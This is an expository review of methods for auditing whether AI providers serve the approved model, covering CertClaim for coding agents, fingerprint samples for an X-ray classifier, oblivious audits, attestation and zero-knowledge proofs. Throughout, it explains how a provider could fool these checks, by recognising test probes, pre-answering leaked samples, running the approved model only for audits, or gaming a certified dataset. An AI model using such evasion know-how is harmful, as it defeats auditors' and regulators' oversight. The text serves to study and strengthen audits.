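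In FARE, Yao and Juarez treat any undeclared change as a breach, and their method can't distinguish a provider that compresses its pictures to save bandwidth from one that does so to hide a swap. They suggest that the auditor could include expected changes when collecting the approved pictures, but they don't test this. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which compares language-model services with stored fingerprints, counts false positives only for the honest model in its reference configuration, so its false-positive rate doesn't measure how often the check would wrongly flag an honest provider that uses different settings.

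Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, study coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code for a customer. An honest provider may change the sampling settings, turn step-by-step reasoning on or off, add its own instructions to the prompt or use an official 8-bit version of the weights. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, only with the model's default configuration, they falsely accused 68.6% of the services.

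Across the models with public weights, using four batches of tasks instead of one raised the false-alarm rate of the behavioural tests from 23.7% to 37.0%. An honest service with different settings does behave differently, and a larger sample makes the difference easier to detect.

A tolerance wide enough to pass every permitted configuration of Qwen3.5-27B detected only 26.3% of substitutes overall. It missed three altered versions of the model that behaved more like the default than three of the permitted configurations did.

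### One list of configurations per claim

CertClaim instead makes the permitted configurations part of the provider's claim. Lu and colleagues list six to nine configurations for each model. They run the genuine model in each configuration, using its public weights or, for closed models, a trusted service, and record how it behaves. They then give the suspect service three coding tasks, each in two variants, and record details such as the order in which it works and how many calls it makes. They also send separate probes, including one that ranks the service's tokens much as Zhu and colleagues do.

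For each listed configuration, the test calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least this unusual from an honest service in that configuration. The test rejects the provider's claim only if every p-value is 5% or less.

A single configuration has to be consistent with all the evidence. Suppose there are two configurations and two kinds of evidence. For each configuration, the combined p-value is twice the smaller of its two p-values, where the doubling corrects for running two tests.

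| Configuration | p-value, behaviour on tasks | p-value, probes | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Reasoning off | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

The service behaves like the genuine model with reasoning on, but answers the probes like the genuine model with reasoning off. If each kind of evidence could be matched to a different configuration, the service would pass. CertClaim rejects the claim because neither configuration fits both kinds of evidence. In one test, this rule detected a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B running in a permitted configuration in every audit, while the looser rule detected it in 66.7% of audits.

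Lu and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level, however much evidence the auditor collects. The proof assumes that an honest provider uses one listed configuration throughout the audit, so a provider that makes an unlisted change can still be falsely accused.

### What an AUC of 0.99 means

Lu and colleagues report most of their results as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen audit of a substitute gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen audit of an honest service. If two audits of an honest service score 1 and 3 and two audits of a substitute score 2 and 4, the substitute scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the AUC reaches 1 when every audit of a substitute scores higher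 than every audit of an honest service.

An AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a test with a perfect AUC could still flag every honest provider if its threshold were too low. Lu and colleagues therefore check false alarms separately. CertClaim's false-alarm rate was consistent with the 5% limit in all 18 combinations of model, task set and agent software they tried, while the MMD test's rate was consistent with it in only one.

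CertClaim's average AUC across those combinations was 0.992. Lu and colleagues also averaged the results for each kind of permitted change. The lowest average was 0.986, for sampling settings, and the average for precision was 0.988. The next table gives the average for each substitute.

| Substitute | CertClaim | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Model from another family | 1.000 | 0.877 |
| Another model from the same developer | 1.000 | 0.976 |
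| The claimed model after further training | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| The claimed model in 4 or 6 bits | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| The claimed model merged with a relative | 0.877 | 0.728 |

A merged model averages the weights of two models. CertClaim failed mostly on merges of the coding model Devstral-Small-2507 with its predecessor, in which Lu and colleagues gave the predecessor a weight of 25% or less. These merges changed the agent's behaviour less than the permitted changes did. More probes didn't help, as the token-ranking probe alone never caught more than 8.3% of the merges. A merge of two models of the same size costs as much to run as either one, so a provider would gain little by serving it, though a regulator that needs to know the exact version might still care.

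CertClaim's detection of the 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B is less secure than its AUC suggests. It relies mainly on probes that a provider might recognise because they don't look like normal coding sessions. When Lu and colleagues had the genuine model answer half of one important set of probes, detection fell to 15%.

The list of permitted configurations is also a policy decision. The developer of Qwen3.5-27B publishes both 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Lu and colleagues chose to count the 8-bit version as honest and the 4-bit version as a substitute, and their method enforces that choice.

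### One changed label and a permitted change of precision

If a regulator approves a classifier with 32-bit weights and lets the provider serve a quantized version, a check that treats one changed label as a breach would probably flag the permitted version. Quantization changed about half the labels of PublicCheck samples in Hoque and colleagues' tests, so a check using five samples would raise an alarm 97% of the time.

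A smaller change would cause fewer false alarms, unless the verifier sent more samples. If a permitted version changes the label of just 2% of samples, a check with five independent samples gives a false alarm 10% of the time, and one with 100 samples does so 87% of the time. Using samples that are better at detecting changes also raises the false alarm rate, because the search for them selects images that small changes affect.

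Allowing a few changed labels does not work either. Retraining only the last layer changes far fewer labels than quantization does, so any limit loose enough to accept the quantized version would also accept the retrained one.

CertClaim's approach is easy to apply to a classifier. The verifier stores one list of labels for each permitted version and raises an alarm only if no list matches all of the service's answers.

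| Sample | 32-bit version | Permitted 8-bit version | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | stop | stop |
| 2 | yield | stop | stop |
| 3 | stop | stop | stop |
| 4 | stop | yield | stop |
| 5 | yield | yield | yield |

The service fails because sample 2 rules out the 32-bit version and sample 4 rules out the 8-bit version. Checking each sample separately would pass the service, since each of its labels appears in at least one list.

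The extra lists can be offset with few additional samples. If a modified classifier differs from each of three permitted versions on half the samples, it matches a particular list of five labels about 3% of the time, and at least one of the three lists up to 9% of the time. A sixth sample reduces the chance of matching any of the three to below 5%.

The provider of the service in the table might also be honest, using the 8-bit version at busy times and the 32-bit version otherwise. The verifier can test for this by resending samples 2 and 4 at different times. If their labels change together, so that the full set always matches one list or the other, the provider is probably switching between permitted versions.

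The verifier could instead throw away every sample on which the permitted versions disagree, and keep a single list. With quantization, this might remove about half the samples, probably including many of the most sensitive ones.

Separate lists avoid that loss, but the verifier has to label the samples with every permitted version. If the developer produces an 8-bit version after approval, the stored labels don't cover it. A verifier with the weights can produce that version itself if it knows the exact quantization procedure, but a verifier with a sealed 32-bit copy has to ask the developer for an 8-bit copy too.

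## How a third party obtains and keeps each kind of access

As an example, a software company has developed a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "normal", "pneumonia" and "other", partly from one hospital's scans, and an auditor has approved it. A cloud firm (the provider) now runs the classifier, and the hospital pays the auditor (the verifier) to check every month that the provider is still running the approved version. Before it can send fingerprint samples, the auditor must persuade the developer or the hospital to hand something over, and it must look after what it receives for as long as the checks continue.

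| What the auditor gets | Who has to agree | What could leak | What the auditor stores | What it must replace after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The developer | The whole model | The file and its hash | The file, the hash and all fingerprint samples |
| Query access to a sealed copy | The developer | Answers that could train an imitation | The copy, or a login to the developer's server | The copy and all fingerprint samples |
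| Training data | The developer and the hospital, within privacy law | Thousands of patients' scans | The scans, preferably encrypted | Nothing, if the new version does the same task on similar scans |
| Reference samples | The hospital, within privacy law | A few patients' scans | The scans | Nothing, on the same condition |

A third party needs little storage or computing power. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 25.6 million weights, which take up about 100 megabytes at four bytes each. To make a sample for it, Bai and colleagues needed 0.82 gigabytes of graphics memory with IBSF, 4.21 with PublicCheck and 7.06 with sensitive samples. A good desktop computer can manage all three. The main difficulties are negotiating access and securing the file, which is small enough for a thief to copy easily.

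*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise called de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any computation on a model but can't copy its weights. It suggests software interfaces, secure research sites and legal agreements as safeguards. For IBSF, one visit to a secure site might be enough for each version of the model. The auditor could compute the model file's hash, make a few thousand samples and leave with only the images and their labels. An auditor working through an interface on the developer's server would have to trust that the interface connected to the approved model.

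A sealed copy reveals less than the weights, but anyone who can query it can collect answers and train an imitation. The developer can limit the number of queries, though a search without gradients needs many more queries than labelling finished samples. The developer can also keep the copy on its own server, but then the auditor loses access if the developer goes out of business, and can't rely on the copy if the developer has something to hide.

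### Patients' scans

The developer may have no right to share the hospital's scans. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that even EU regulators must follow strict principles of necessity and proportionality when they handle personal data. An auditor will find it easier to justify asking for 20 scans than for 12,000.

Wang and colleagues report that PublicCheck's detection rates stayed similar when they trained its autoencoder on 5% or 10% of a dataset instead of 20%, although the reconstructed images became less realistic. A hospital could therefore share fewer scans.

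In Wang and colleagues' arrangement, the developer encrypts a sample of the training images before sending it to the independent server, and gives the key to the model's reseller, who never sees the images. The server can't read them until the reseller supplies the key, which protects them if someone steals them before the work begins. The server sees the images once it starts training the autoencoder, so the hospital still has to trust the server.

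Fingerprint samples can expose patients too. Bai and colleagues describe their samples as almost indistinguishable from the original images, so a sample made from a patient's X-ray still shows that patient's chest. The auditor sends it to the cloud firm, and a public verification service would also release such samples to other customers. Samples made from a public collection, or from scans whose patients have agreed to this use, are safer.

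### When the developer updates the model

After an update, the old samples would probably be worse at detecting later changes, even if the auditor had the new version label them again. The search placed them near the old decision boundary, and the new boundary may lie elsewhere. A developer that updates its model four times a year therefore has to give the auditor access four times a year.

US law has made planned updates to medical devices easier since December 2022. A developer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. In its final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks developers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess the benefits and risks.

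Such a plan can bring improvements to patients sooner, but the auditor may not hear of a new version until it is already in use. The auditor's contract should therefore require access to each new version before its release.

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. As Cen and Alur explain, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market and again whenever someone substantially modifies it. A substantial modification is roughly a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

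These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

A fingerprint check can show the hospital that the cloud firm isn't running the version the auditor approved, but not whether the change is substantial in this sense. To determine that, someone has to compare the new version with the developer's plan. If the cloud firm compressed the model on its own initiative to save money, the plan is unlikely to cover it.

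### How much access an auditor should have

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a backdoor. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

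With the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for failures, examine the model's internal signals, and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. With the training data and documentation, they can trace a problem to its source. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results.

Cen and Alur think every auditor should have at least query access, mainly because auditors can definitely attribute an answer to the system that gave it, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. Query access also protects the developer's secrets, is cheap enough to use often, and lets the auditor reuse the same tests after the developer changes how it trains the model. But they agree that queries can miss problems and that some audits need more, such as the model's probabilities.

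The hospital's auditor could follow both positions. For the approval, it should ask for the weights and training records, because no later integrity check will detect a backdoor already in the approved model. For the monthly checks, it needs answers from the service, because the cloud firm could show the auditor one file and run another.

Two of Cen and Alur's arguments are weaker for fingerprint samples, though. The auditor can't simply reuse the samples after an update. And unless the cloud firm treats the test like any other query, an answer isn't evidence about the model that reads patients' scans.

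Cen and Alur also compare an audit to a legal case. The auditor starts from a presumption, and whoever disputes it has the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that the cloud firm is running the approved model, the hospital needs evidence that it isn't, such as a changed label. A regulator could also reverse the presumption and make the cloud firm prove that it is running the approved model, but a few matching labels would be weak proof.

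### Why samples must stay secret

If the cloud firm gets a fingerprint sample before the check, it can run the approved model on the sample and store the answer, or train a modified model to give the same label. The firm receives every sample the auditor sends, so a sample is no longer secret after its first use.

Wang and colleagues recommend using each sample only once and setting a time limit on it. If several customers received the same samples, the cloud firm could pose as a customer, buy a set and prepare for the next hospital's check.

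Reusing samples would make the check much weaker. Suppose a modified model changes the labels of half the samples. Five secret samples then detect the change 97% of the time. If the cloud firm already knows half of the auditor's pool and answers those samples correctly, a random sample reveals the change only 25% of the time, and five samples detect it 76% of the time.

Generating enough samples to use each one only once takes little compute. If 200 hospitals each run a monthly check with seven samples, about the number Wang and colleagues suggest, they need 16,800 samples a year. PublicCheck would take about 80 hours to generate these on one graphics card, and IBSF about 18, at the speeds Bai and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 on large photographs.

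Bai and colleagues also tested what happens when samples leak. They made 1,000 extra IBSF samples for a CIFAR-10 classifier and gave them to a simulated attacker. The attacker added a backdoor to the classifier in one test and retrained it on a mislabelled image in another, both times training it to keep its original labels on the leaked samples.

The leaked samples eventually detected nothing, but the detection rate for samples the attacker had not seen fell by only about 10%. If the rate for a single sample fell from 60% to 50%, for example, the auditor would need five samples instead of four to reach 95% detection.

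Bai and colleagues attribute this to the variety of their starting images. Samples made from different images lie near different parts of the boundary, so preparing for some of them gives little protection against the others. The hospital's auditor should also start from many different scans. But chest X-rays resemble one another more than CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles do, so a leak might do more damage.

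The test doesn't cover a provider that recognises new samples when they arrive. Both groups try to prevent recognition by making their samples look ordinary, but in Bai and colleagues' example pictures, PublicCheck's changes were easier to see than IBSF's.

Making test inputs look natural offers limited protection, because a cloud provider can use software to look for them. When the provider could recognise the tests, the five methods that Hoque and colleagues examined no longer needed fewer queries than ordinary inputs.

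### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

An auditor that can't hide its test inputs might still be able to hide which answers it uses. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) proposes a way to do this when a regulator can require the provider to take part.

They designed it for fairness audits, which compare how often a classifier makes a favourable decision for two groups of people. These audits are easy to cheat. If an auditor sends 400 queries, half for each group, a provider can change two answers and reduce the measured gap by one percentage point.

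The proposed audit works as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of inputs.
2. The provider labels all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits it to those labels without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks some of the inputs at random and retrieves their labels by private information retrieval. It sends an encrypted request, the provider combines this with the whole table of labels, and only the auditor can decrypt the result.

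The provider never learns which labels the auditor read, and the digest prevents it from changing them during the audit. Retrieval took about one millisecond from a 128-kilobyte table and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte table.

The auditor also includes canaries, which are inputs whose true labels it already knows, perhaps from the provider's public service. Suppose the provider falsifies m of the N labels, and each of k canaries has a probability q of being indistinguishable from the other inputs. The auditor then catches at least one false label with probability

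1 − (1 − qm/N)^k.

Godinot and colleagues used this formula to estimate how often an auditor would catch a provider that hides half of its unfairness. The table shows some of their estimates for 50 canaries.

| Data, and the groups compared | False labels, ordinary audit | False labels, oblivious audit | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
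| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The oblivious audit's roughly doubled detection depends on how sure the provider wants to be of passing. All the counts for that audit match a provider that removes the whole gap between the groups, while the counts for the ordinary audit are for removing half of it. The provider therefore falsifies four times as many labels in the oblivious audit, which is twice the share because the agreed set is twice as large as the ordinary audit set. A provider that removed only half the gap would falsify the same share of labels in both audits, and the auditor would catch it equally often, but it would pass the oblivious audit only about half the time.

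Godinot and colleagues didn't test integrity checks, where a provider has an easier way to cheat. The cloud firm could keep a copy of the approved classifier and use it to label the entire agreed set. Every label would then be correct, so it wouldn't matter which ones the auditor read.

To catch this, the hospital could send some of the agreed X-rays through the normal service, and the auditor could compare the answers with the labels in the table. A difference would suggest that the cloud firm uses one model for audits and another for patients. But the firm knows which X-rays are in the agreed set and could watch for them.

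Godinot and colleagues describe a stronger alternative, in which the provider runs its model on encrypted inputs that it can't read. This needs no agreed set, but it takes a lot of computing and often requires changes to the model. In an integrity check, the hospital would also have to encrypt its patients' scans in the same way, or the cloud firm could tell which inputs were tests by their encryption.

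### Proof from the provider

Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs require more cooperation from the provider, but the auditor needs to know much less about the model. For the later checks, the auditor needs only a short code that identifies the approved version, not gradients, training data or fingerprint samples.

With secure hardware, the auditor first records a hash of the approved weights and the software that runs them. The cloud firm loads the weights and software into a protected part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment. The processor hashes what the firm loaded and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with its own record.

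This shows that the approved model is running on that machine, but a patient's result could still come from another machine. To rule that out, the hardware also has to sign a certificate for each answer, linking the answer to the scan and the weights.

In *Beyond Training*, a study of large commercial AI services, Ansari (2026) estimates that the basic form of attestation is roughly two to three years from deployment. Suitable hardware is already on the market, but none of the four vendors in the study offers this attestation through its model interface. Ansari puts certificates for individual answers five to ten years away. The hospital may get the basic form sooner, because some cloud firms already rent protected virtual machines that could run a small classifier.

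Attestation also makes updates easier, since the auditor only needs the hash of each new version it approves. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume nobody has broken the chip's protection. The hash has to cover everything that affects the answer, including any software that crops or resizes the scan. Ansari doesn't consider any of the 20 mechanisms in the study adequate against a provider with the resources of a state.

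Zero-knowledge proofs let an auditor check the model without trusting the chip. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. When the model is approved, the auditor confirms that the commitment matches it. For each scan it labels, the cloud firm then computes a proof that those weights produce that label. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof.

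Ansari reports that producing the proofs for the largest models would take orders of magnitude more time and computing than is commercially viable, and estimates that the method is five to ten years away. Researchers have demonstrated it on small models, so an X-ray classifier is a more realistic candidate.

The hospital could reduce the proving work by demanding proofs for only a few randomly chosen cases, after it has received the answers. A cloud firm that runs a substitute but keeps a copy of the approved model could still prove any answer on which the two models agree, so the hospital would catch the substitution only by demanding a proof for a case where they differ. It would therefore need about as many proofs as a check with ordinary images needs queries. At the rates Hoque and colleagues measured, that is at least about 1,250 for a retrained last layer.

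A valid proof can mislead if it covers the wrong claim. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, 2026) studied schemes that prove how well a model performs on a fixed audit dataset. By manipulating the training data, they obtained a certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that was less than 30% accurate on new samples from the same distribution. They also presented a protocol designed to prevent this.

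If the X-ray classifier's developer had won approval this way, the cloud firm could prove every month that it was running the approved model, but patients would still get wrong results. The auditor should therefore base its approval on scans the developer could not have seen before it finished training the model.
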